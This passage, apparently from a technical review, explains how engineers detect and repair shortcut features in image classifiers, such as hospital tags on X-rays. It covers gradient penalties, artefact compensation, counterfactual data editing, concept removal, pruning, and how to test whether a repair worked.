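Blur, contrast and a patient's age have no location in an image, so covering part of the image can't test for them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, report that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. To look for these shortcuts, they took 46,894 normal X-rays, adjusted the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained "detective" networks to tell the adjusted half from the rest. A network trained this way can have learned to detect contrast or sharpness but not disease. If it can still tell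 COVID-19 images from others, the collection contains the shortcut. This doesn't show whether a particular diagnostic network uses the shortcut, but the engineer can test that by changing the contrast of whole images.

Changing the patient's age or the direction of the X-ray beam in an existing image requires an image generator. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built one that can change the view. The beam passes from front to back in one view, often with the patient lying down, and from back to front in the other, with the patient standing. They trained ten networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on data in which the view was increasingly associated with the disease. Then they changed the view in the images and counted how often the prediction changed.

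The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% for the network trained without this bias to 47% for the one with the strongest bias. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The 11% is a control, since it measures how often predictions change when no bias related to the view has been planted. An engineer with only one network lacks this baseline and would struggle to interpret a result of, say, 20%.

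Part of the 11% may come from the edits. In a separate evaluation, another classifier's predictions matched the original effusion status for only about 73% of images after an edit changed the view. Either that classifier made mistakes or some edits also added or removed fluid. Where an edit added or removed fluid, the diagnostic network's prediction should have changed.

The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the image and the properties the user wants to change. Suppose the X-rays of patients lying down come mostly from a portable machine that prints a small arrow on the image. A generator trained on them may learn to add the arrow when asked to show a patient lying down. If the network being tested uses the arrow, the engineer would wrongly conclude that it uses the patient's position. Xing and colleagues accept that the assumption probably fails in real data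 and cannot be tested with observational data, but they argue that the edited images can still be useful.

### Changing the model

The engineer can also leave the image alone and change something inside the network. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied how practitioners do this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's internal activity into components, each with example images and a short description. The attribution of a component is

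Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

where aⱼ is how active the component is and y is the score for a label. If a component has an activity of 2 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit, its attribution is 0.6. That is also how much the score should fall without the component, provided the slope stays the same. Practitioners could check this by moving a slider m between −1 and 1, which changes the activity to aⱼ(1 + m). At −1 the component is off, and at 1 its activity doubles.

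Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers each spent about 40 minutes on two problems. In the first, words written on a picture caused a wrong classification. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job. For each problem, participants first saw only the attributions and then got the sliders.

All eight participants corrected both errors. All eight recognised the second error, and seven recognised the first. The other participant fixed the first error in four attempts without working out that the written words were causing it.

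The perfect success rate is weak evidence of how well the method works on difficult faults. Labarta and colleagues describe it as a ceiling effect, since both faults were easy to see in the pictures. Participants also saw the correct label, so they knew when to stop.

Fixing an error is weak evidence of having found its cause, as the participant who fixed one without understanding it shows. Suppose switching off an irrelevant component reverses a borderline prediction one time in ten. Someone who tries four such components then has a 34% chance of reversing the prediction at least once. As a control, an engineer could switch off other components with similar attributions and count how many also reverse the prediction. None of the reported results include such a control.

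Boosting the right answer is even less informative. Seven participants tried switching off components they suspected, which tests whether the error depends on them. Two instead strengthened components that favoured the correct label. When CLIP called a banana a zebra, one of these two first weakened components for text and then strengthened components for bananas. The second step would probably have helped no matter what had caused the mistake.

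Before using the sliders, the two participants who expressed strong trust relied on how plausible the explanation seemed. Afterward, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded, which is a better basis, although participants always used the sliders second, so practice may have contributed. Three participants worried that changing one component would affect others, and three pointed out that correcting single images doesn't show that the correction works in general. The second concern seems especially important because each task had only two images. The component for "woman" was among the most important in both tasks, so switching it off everywhere could easily cause new errors.

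### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In their position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining how a model works could be a way of evaluating it, alongside accuracy scores, which can miss a shortcut. But they think an interpretation deserves this role only if it meets three standards:

- **Falsifiable:** some test could show that it is wrong.
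- **Reproducible:** it holds across repeated runs, small changes and new kinds of data.
- **Predictive:** it states in advance what the model will do under new conditions.

The main example is a translation model that has to choose a gender for "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form is then active in every sentence about a doctor. One reader says the neuron responds to doctors, which would make the model biased, and another says it responds to men, which would be harmless. Both readings fit all of the training data. Telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse, where the neuron should be active under one reading but not the other.

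Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none clearly meets all of them. Attention, the source of many heat maps, fails all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because their components can depend on the training data. In one case, a component linked to a chatbot's refusals did not carry over from conversations to ordinary web text. Five of the twelve ratings are "maybe", and the paper gives no scoring procedure, so the ratings are best treated as informed opinions.

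When a test changes the input, the test seems to do the evaluating, while the interpretation only suggests what to test. If adding a tag changes the network's output for 88% of images, that finding would be true even if nobody had computed a heat map. But an engineer can't try every possible edit, so a heat map can help by suggesting the tag. The case for treating interpretation as evaluation is stronger when it predicts failures that no existing test covers. This is the third standard, and by the paper's own ratings, no method clearly meets it.

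### Used does not mean wrong

An intervention test can show that a network uses a feature, but not that using it is a fault. Ravuru and Srivastava also confirmed ten features in classifiers that detect toxic comments, including derogatory language and mentions of particular demographic groups. Removing either kind changed the output. Most people would object to a classifier that treats the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, but derogatory language is an obvious thing for it to use.

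The X-ray view is a harder case. Xing and colleagues note that patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so they are more likely to be X-rayed lying down. One radiologist could therefore argue that the view is real evidence of illness. Another could reply that the network will report too many effusions in a ward where all patients are lying down. They can agree that changing the view alters 47% of the predictions and still disagree about whether the network is faulty. The engineer can measure how many false alarms the network raises in such a ward, but whether that makes the network unsuitable depends on where the hospital plans to use it and how much harm a false alarm does there.

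## Repairing the model from expert feedback and checking the repair

Once the experts decide that the knee network should not use the hospital tag, the engineer can change the training images, the training objective or the network's weights. The obvious repair is to cover every tag and retrain, which worked for the bone radiographs that Physics World described. This isn't always possible, because the hospital may have bought the network without its training images, the tag may lie on top of bone, and a shortcut such as brightness has no location to cover.

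### Penalising a forbidden region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark the parts of each training image that should not matter and penalise the network for being sensitive to them. During training, the network minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σₚ (Aₙₚ × ∂/∂xₙₚ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The subscript n indexes the images, k the classes and p the pixels. The label yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The value of pixel p in image n is xₙₚ, and the mask Aₙₚ is 1 if an expert has forbidden that pixel and 0 otherwise. The θⱼ are the network's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The first term measures wrong answers, the middle term is the new penalty, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights.

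Suppose the gradient in the middle term is 0.02 for a pixel in the tag and 0.05 for a pixel in the joint. If λ₁ is 1,000 and the expert has masked only the tag, the tag pixel adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss, and the joint pixel adds nothing, however sensitive the network is to it.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on ordinary digits. When they masked the squares, accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

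An engineer can't choose λ₁ by maximizing validation accuracy, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

Experts don't have to mask every image. In a toy task with two equally valid rules, masks on about 1,000 images (5% of the data) made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

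Explanatory interactive learning collects such corrections in rounds. In the version Teso and Kersting used in 2019, the algorithm picks some examples and shows the user its predictions with an explanation of each. The user points out features the model should not have used, and the algorithm updates the model. Schramowski and colleagues applied the approach to deep networks in 2020, and Pesenti and colleagues cite that work as an example of domain experts correcting confounding in scientific studies.

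Working in rounds lets the experts see what the network uses instead of the forbidden feature, but judging explanations one by one takes time. Order effects seem minor, as the experiments with blurred faces showed. However, Pesenti and colleagues also mention a study by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who could correct a model trusted it less afterwards, so readers in later rounds may judge the network more harshly even if it has improved.

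### Suppressing an artefact inside the network

Class Artifact Compensation changes the network's internal activity and so also works for shortcuts without a location. Anders and colleagues introduced it in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). The engineer first finds a direction h for the artefact, as TCAV does for a concept. For an image x with activations a(x) in some layer, the method then computes

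a′(x) = a(x) + γ(x) h

where γ(x) sets how far to move the activations along h. Suppose h has length 1 and points towards "tag", and activity along it averages 5 for tagged X-rays and 1 for untagged ones. One version of the method, p-ClArC, needs no retraining. Whenever the network processes an X-ray, p-ClArC sets the activity along h to 1, so a typical tagged X-ray gets γ = −4 and looks untagged to the later layers. The other version, a-ClArC, sets the activity to 5 for every image while the engineer retrains the network. Since every image now seems to have a tag, the tag no longer helps to predict arthritis, and the network has to use something else.

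Either version can also affect a legitimate feature. Moving along h leaves "narrowed joint" unchanged only if the direction for that feature is at right angles to h. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, subtracting 4 units along h also subtracts 1 unit of "narrowed joint", and the network may miss a mild case. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, call this collateral damage and give the example of a skin cancer network in which the colours of a suspicious lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. A later variant reduces the damage by changing only images that seem to contain the artefact.

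Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine such repairs with the search for faults. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find a suspicious pattern, either by clustering explanations or by looking at the images that matter most to each internal feature.
2. Label the images that contain the artefact, compute its direction h and use h to locate the artefact in each image.
3. Repair the network with a gradient penalty or Class Artifact Compensation.
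4. Insert the artefact into test images, measure accuracy again, and repeat the procedure if necessary.

One artefact was the letter "L" that radiologists place next to a child's hand to mark the side of the body. The hands in the dataset are all scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger in images of smaller hands, and the network could estimate a child's age from the letter's size. Inspecting internal features revealed this shortcut, but clustering the explanations did not.

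In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues used gradient penalties to repair a skin lesion network in three rounds, for skin markers, plasters and rulers. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.8% on images with an inserted ruler, from 71.5% to 74.5% with an inserted plaster, and from 71.8% to 72.4% with an inserted skin marker. Accuracy on the original images barely changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%. The gains are modest, but an inserted object can cover part of the lesion, so even a perfect repair might not have raised accuracy on these images to the level on the originals.

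The 2025 paper extends the procedure to four medical datasets and reduces the labelling work. An expert labels a few images that contain the artefact, and the program computes h and ranks all other images by the score hᵀa(x). The expert checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the program recomputes h. If 50 of 5,000 X-rays contain a tag, for example, the expert might find most of them among the top 200. In the experiments, this ranking also revealed rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

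The automatic masks need checking too. One planted artefact was the black surround of a microscope image, and the networks responded mainly to the edge of the dark area, so the masks covered the edge and missed much of the rest. A penalty based on such a mask would still let the network use the unmasked part. Pahde and colleagues also warn that an unusual pattern may reflect valid clinical reasoning that the network seldom needs, so an expert has to approve each suspected artefact before the repair.

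### Adding edited training images

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, repair the training data instead. Their main example is a network that detects tennis rackets in everyday photographs. It found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs that also showed a person but only 41.2% in those that didn't. Hiding the person changed the network's answer 63% of the time. In one photograph, the person seemed irrelevant according to the saliency map, yet the network missed the racket once the person was hidden.

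The repair adds edited photographs until people appear equally often with and without a racket. Suppose 90 photographs show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person, and 90 neither. The method adds 80 edited copies to each of the two small groups, so that all four groups have 90. It makes half of these copies by removing an object and half by adding one. If it only removed people from racket photographs, every grey box left by the editing would appear with a racket, and the network could learn to detect grey boxes.

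For the knee network, this is harder because the engineer can add or remove a tag but not arthritis. Suppose 90 of 100 X-rays of arthritic knees have a tag, and 10 of 100 X-rays of healthy knees do. She copies every X-ray, covering the tag if there is one and pasting one in if there isn't. Each class now has 100 X-rays with a tag and 100 without. But 90 of the 100 X-rays with a covered corner show arthritic knees, so a covered corner predicts arthritis as well as the tag did. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

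The engineer could reduce the problem by covering the same corner in 80 of the original untagged healthy X-rays, so that both classes have 90 covered corners. Pasted tags have the opposite imbalance, since 90 of them are on healthy knees. She could even that out by pasting a new tag over the old one in 80 of the original arthritic X-rays.

Plumb and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier repairs, including the gradient penalty, and that the repaired networks also did better on two other photo collections without further training. They measured the accuracy gaps between groups only on unedited photos, so a network could not improve its result by recognising the edits.

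### Removing concepts that users reject

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a set of concepts that people can inspect, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the label from those scores. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let users delete the concepts they consider spurious. Deleting a concept may not be enough, because other concepts can carry the same information or the model may have learned too little else to do its task. Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model:

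1. It scores every training image for the deleted concepts.
2. It weights the images so that those scores no longer predict the label.
3. It edits images in which background and label go together as usual, for instance by putting bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.
4. It retrains the model on the weighted and edited images.

To calculate the weights, a second classifier learns to distinguish the real data from a copy with shuffled labels. It estimates the probability η that an image's scores and label come from the shuffled copy, and the image gets the weight η / (1 − η). Suppose there are 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water and 45 landbirds on land. Shuffling would produce about 25 of each. For a waterbird on land, η is 25 / (25 + 5) = 0.83, and its weight is 5. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.56. The weighted total is 25 in every group,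 so the background no longer predicts the bird.

Six users each went through the deletion step for two kinds of model and two photograph collections. PIP-Net represents concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM represents them as words. The table shows the average accuracy in the worst group, meaning the group of images on which the model did worst:

| Model and photographs | Original | After deletion | Deletion and ordinary retraining | Deletion and CBDebug |
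|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did best of these options in every row, but deletion alone made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model has too few concepts, roughly 10 to 30, to make up for the deleted ones. PIP-Net has 100 to 200. The results for Post-hoc CBM also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points around the 51.9%, so a single repair could turn out far better or far worse.

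### When experts mark different regions

All these methods need someone to decide what the model should not use. Suppose three radiologists mark forbidden regions for a chest X-ray network. All three mark the hospital tag, two mark the image border, and one marks the apex, the top of the lung. The engineer can combine their masks in several ways:

| Rule | Tag (3 of 3) | Border (2 of 3) | Apex (1 of 3) | Main risk |
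|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union: forbid what anyone marked | 1 | 1 | 1 | The network stops using a real sign of disease |
| Intersection: forbid what everyone marked | 1 | 0 | 0 | A shortcut in the border survives |
| Share of votes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | The border shortcut may survive, and a real sign may lose influence |

The union is the most dangerous because tuberculosis often affects the apex, and a network that learns to ignore the apex could miss patients whose disease appears nowhere else. The toy task from Ross and colleagues shows how forbidding a valid feature can reduce accuracy. When the mask left only the pixels for one valid rule, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But when they masked those pixels and left the rest, the network was less accurate than an unmasked one until it had enough data to learn the other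 rule.

Using the share of votes as the mask weight seems a fair compromise, and Ross and colleagues mention weighted masks as future work. Their formula squares the mask, so a weight of 0.67 gives 44% of the full penalty and 0.33 gives only 11%. Entering the square root of each share makes the penalty match the votes. Even a small penalty can suppress a rare sign, because using that sign correctly improves the network's answers on very few training images.

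Voting on the apex is probably a mistake anyway, because the radiologist who marked it may have a specific reason. If a text label sometimes covers the apex, she can forbid the region in just those X-rays, because each image has its own mask. If she thinks the network uses the brightness of the apex, a mask can't forbid the brightness without also forbidding the signs of disease there, so the engineer could try suppressing a direction that represents brightness inside the network.

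If the radiologists still disagree, the engineer can train one network with the apex in the mask and one without it, then compare them on patients who have disease only in the apex. She should also run an intervention test on the border, because the dispute matters less if the network doesn't use the border.

Experts who agree on the region may still outline it differently. In the face experiment, participants' boxes covered about 75% of the face on average. If a mask covered only three-quarters of a tag, the network might still recognise the tag from the uncovered part. Ross and colleagues use a penalty instead of deleting the masked pixels partly because human masks can be imprecise.

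Theoretical work offers some help when feedback is wrong. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) studies a setting in which the algorithm proposes a model and the user accepts it or points out a mistake. The algorithm efficiently finds the right model even if the feedback is noisy, under certain assumptions about how the possible models relate to each other.

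A repair method can allow for mistaken feedback by reducing a candidate's weight when feedback contradicts it, without ruling it out. As a simplified example, suppose each contradiction halves the weight, and one of five corrections is wrong. The right candidate keeps 1/2 of its weight, while a rival that the other four corrections contradict keeps 1/16. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) studies a related setting, in which users name features that distinguish one example from another. Such methods work for occasional mistakes, but if most radiologists share a misconception, the wrong candidate will keep the most weight.

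*Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) suggests that a model should accept a correction fully when one user is adapting it, but should balance corrections against its existing knowledge when several users share it. This is sensible for a hospital network, although the right balance is a matter of judgement. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) lists two principles that are hard to combine here: always honouring feedback, so that users don't give up, and making changes easy to reverse. The engineer can't honour contradictory masks, but she can store each expert's mask separately, record which ones she used, and keep the earlier version of the network.

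The experiment with six users shows how hard it is to measure the effect of disagreement on a repair. After users deleted concepts from Post-hoc CBM's bird models, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 18.8 points across the six sessions. Differences between the starting models could explain this spread, since the standard deviation was 20.7 points when a language model chose the concepts for the three starting models. Enouen and Galhotra do warn that inaccurate feedback can undermine the repair. A study of conflicting expert masks would have to apply each expert's mask to the same starting network, with several training runs per mask.

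### Weaknesses that no reader has noticed

A hospital that buys a network may have only untagged X-rays to test it on. The heat maps look fine, the radiologists approve, and the network fails when tagged X-rays arrive. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, address this situation by weakening whatever the inspected images don't use. They multiply the activity aᵢ of each internal feature by

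cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

where E[aᵢ²] is the average squared activity over the images that the experts approved, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Suppose λ is 1. A feature for the joint with an average squared activity of 9 keeps 90% of its strength. A feature for the tag, which was never active, gets a factor of 0 and disappears. The experts don't have to know that the tag exists.

The same formula can also weaken useful features. If a rare bone disease activates a feature only occasionally, with an average squared activity of 0.25, the feature keeps just 20% of its strength. The method can't distinguish a shortcut from a disease when both are missing from the approved images. Before using it on a medical network, the engineer should therefore include as many rare conditions as possible in those images.

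A single internal feature often responds to several things, such as both tags and bone edges, so Linhardt and colleagues propose a second version, PCA-EGEM. It first finds the main patterns of activity in the approved images and then prunes along those patterns. In a test with digits, the simple version handled a small mark in the corner but not blur, a colour shift or a missing part of the digit, while PCA-EGEM handled all four.

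In their clearest experiment, Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. The resulting classifier was 92.4% accurate on ordinary reviews, but only 50% accurate when every test review ended with that sentence. After they applied PCA-EGEM using 2,000 reviews without the sentence, accuracy fell to 90.1% on ordinary reviews and rose to 88.8% on reviews with it. The 38.8-point gain is worth the 2.3-point loss if the sentence may appear in use, but the engineer in this situation sees only the loss.

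She also can't measure which pruning strength works best against a shortcut she doesn't know about. Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that keeps accuracy on the available data within a set margin, for which they suggest 1% to 5%. This doesn't always work. In a mountain-bike task where a grey frame served as the shortcut, none of the methods improved accuracy on framed images over the original network. For skin lesions, PCA-EGEM improved accuracy on images with a coloured patch by more than ten points but did not remove the patch's effect entirely. Ordinary retraining on clean skin images hardly helped, so training on clean examples doesn't necessarily stop a network from using a shortcut.

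The effects can also differ between groups of people. One classifier for blond hair counted shirt collars as evidence against it. After pruning, the classifier found more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, but fewer of those wearing hats or shown in blurry photographs, where the hair was hard to see and the classifier had apparently relied on weaker clues.

Ross and colleagues offer another approach for when nobody knows what to forbid. They train a network, find the pixels to which it is most sensitive, and forbid those pixels when training a second network. The second network then has to solve the task differently. After several rounds, an expert chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits with grey squares, the second network matched the ordinary accuracy, although later ones sometimes relied on the squares again. The method requires retraining, but it gives experts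 an alternative to compare with a network that looks acceptable on its own.

### A better map is not proof

After a repair, the network may still depend on the tag even if a new heat map no longer highlights it, because the gradient penalty trains the network directly on a quantity that many heat maps show. For example, a network's output could be f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the function from the discussion of gradient methods, where x is the brightness of the tag (2 for a tag and 0 for none). The function is flat at x = 2, so a gradient map would not show the tag and the penalty would be zero, yet removing the tag would lower the output from 1 to 0. A network could satisfy the penalty by levelling off in this way while still depending on the tag.

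The 2023 experiments by Pahde and colleagues show that maps and reliance can come apart in practice. They planted a piece of text in images of one type of skin lesion and repaired several networks. They then measured how much of the heat map's total relevance fell on the text, and how accurate the networks were when every test image contained it:

| Network and repair | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with the text in every image | Accuracy on the original images |
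|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unrepaired | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16, gradient penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, unrepaired | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18, gradient penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, unrepaired | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

For VGG-16, the maps improved greatly, but the text still ruined most predictions. For EfficientNet-B0, the maps looked slightly worse after a repair that nearly restored accuracy. An engineer who judged by the maps would have approved the VGG-16 repair and rejected the much better EfficientNet one. Only ResNet-18 improved greatly on both measures. The networks differ in more than the repair, and Pahde and colleagues retrained only the last layers, which may have been too little for VGG-16. Neither fact would help someone who had seen only the maps judge whether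 a repair had worked.

Other researchers train networks to produce better-looking maps. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, found that further training on blurred photographs can improve accuracy while the heat maps stay distorted. They therefore train a network so that its map of a blurred photograph matches another network's map of the sharp original. By calling the result more faithful, they mean faithful to the sharp photograph. They acknowledge that the distorted map shows which parts of the blurred photograph matter to the first network's prediction. An engineer debugging that network may need to see the distorted map.

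### Testing the repaired network

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Faulty or Ready?* and found that they judge subjectively, with no standard method, when a model is ready for use. The engineer can make this decision less dependent on her mood after a long repair by writing down, before she starts, which tests the network must pass and how much accuracy she is willing to lose.

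The results should be broken down by group. Suppose each hospital has its own tag, and 90% of the test X-rays carry a tag that points to the right diagnosis. The other 10% have no tag. The repair changes the results as follows:

| Test X-rays | Share | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the helpful tag | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Without a tag | 10% | 60% | 84% |
| All | 100% | 94.2% | 89.4% |

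Average accuracy falls by 4.8 points, from 94.2% (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60) to 89.4% (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 84). Out of 1,000 X-rays, the repaired network makes 72 more mistakes on tagged X-rays and 24 fewer on untagged ones. Someone who saw only the average would reject the repair, even though accuracy rose by 24 points on untagged X-rays, which show how well the network works without the tag.

Whether this is an improvement depends on where the hospital will use the network. If p is the share of X-rays with a helpful tag, the repair loses 8p points of average accuracy on tagged X-rays and gains 24(1 − p) on the others. The two are equal at p = 0.75, so the repaired network is more accurate on average wherever fewer than three-quarters of the X-rays have such a tag. At a hospital without tags, it is right 84% of the time instead of 60%. If the old tags are certain to remain, the unrepaired network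 makes fewer mistakes overall, but it fails far more often for patients whose X-rays lack one.

Enouen and Galhotra found a similar trade-off in photographs of celebrities when a language model chose the concepts. CBDebug reduced average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7% but raised accuracy in the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3%.

The weaker group needs to be large enough to measure. With 100 untagged X-rays, the margins of error are about 10 percentage points before the repair and 7 after it, so a rise from 60% to 84% is convincing. With only 20, the network would go from 12 right answers to about 17, which could easily be luck. The engineer should also separate arthritic from healthy knees in each group, since a network that diagnosed arthritis more often could become more accurate on arthritic knees but less accurate on healthy ones. This example lacks a further group, X-rays whose tag points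 to the wrong diagnosis, which she may have to collect or create by swapping tags.

All of this requires fresh data. If the engineer has tried ten repairs and kept the one with the best result on the untagged X-rays, that result probably overstates how well the repair works. She should set aside some X-rays for a final test, preferably including some from a hospital whose images weren't used in training. These should be unedited, because a network trained on pasted tags may have learned to ignore them while still using real ones.

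Researchers can then repeat the intervention test on new X-rays. Before the repair, adding the tag changed the network's prediction to arthritis for 88% of the X-rays, and adding a blank patch did so for 5%. If the tag now changes 6% and the patch still changes 5%, the repair has probably worked for this tag. If the tag changes 40%, the repair has only partly worked, however dark the tag is on the heat map. It is also worth testing what happens when the tag is removed from X-rays of arthritic knees, because the network may still rely on the tag to detect mild arthritis even if the tag no longer causes false alarms.

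A network that no longer uses the tag may now rely on a substitute. After users deleted background concepts from Post-hoc CBM's bird models, ordinary retraining introduced new ones. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree", which had been among the most important concepts. In the knee network, the substitute might be an overexposed corner that appears on X-rays from the same hospital. The network would then pass the test with the tag, but its accuracy at a new hospital would hardly improve.

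To look for substitute shortcuts, the engineer can cluster the repaired network's explanations again and show the experts maps from both versions without revealing which is which. If they suspect something new, she needs another intervention test and perhaps another repair. Pahde and colleagues kept the earlier penalties in place in each new round so that the network would not relearn an old shortcut. Still, when they repaired its use of rulers, the relevance on skin markers rose slightly, from 12.8% to 14.6%. The rise was probably harmless, since accuracy with an inserted skin marker did not fall, but only repeating the earlier test could establish that.
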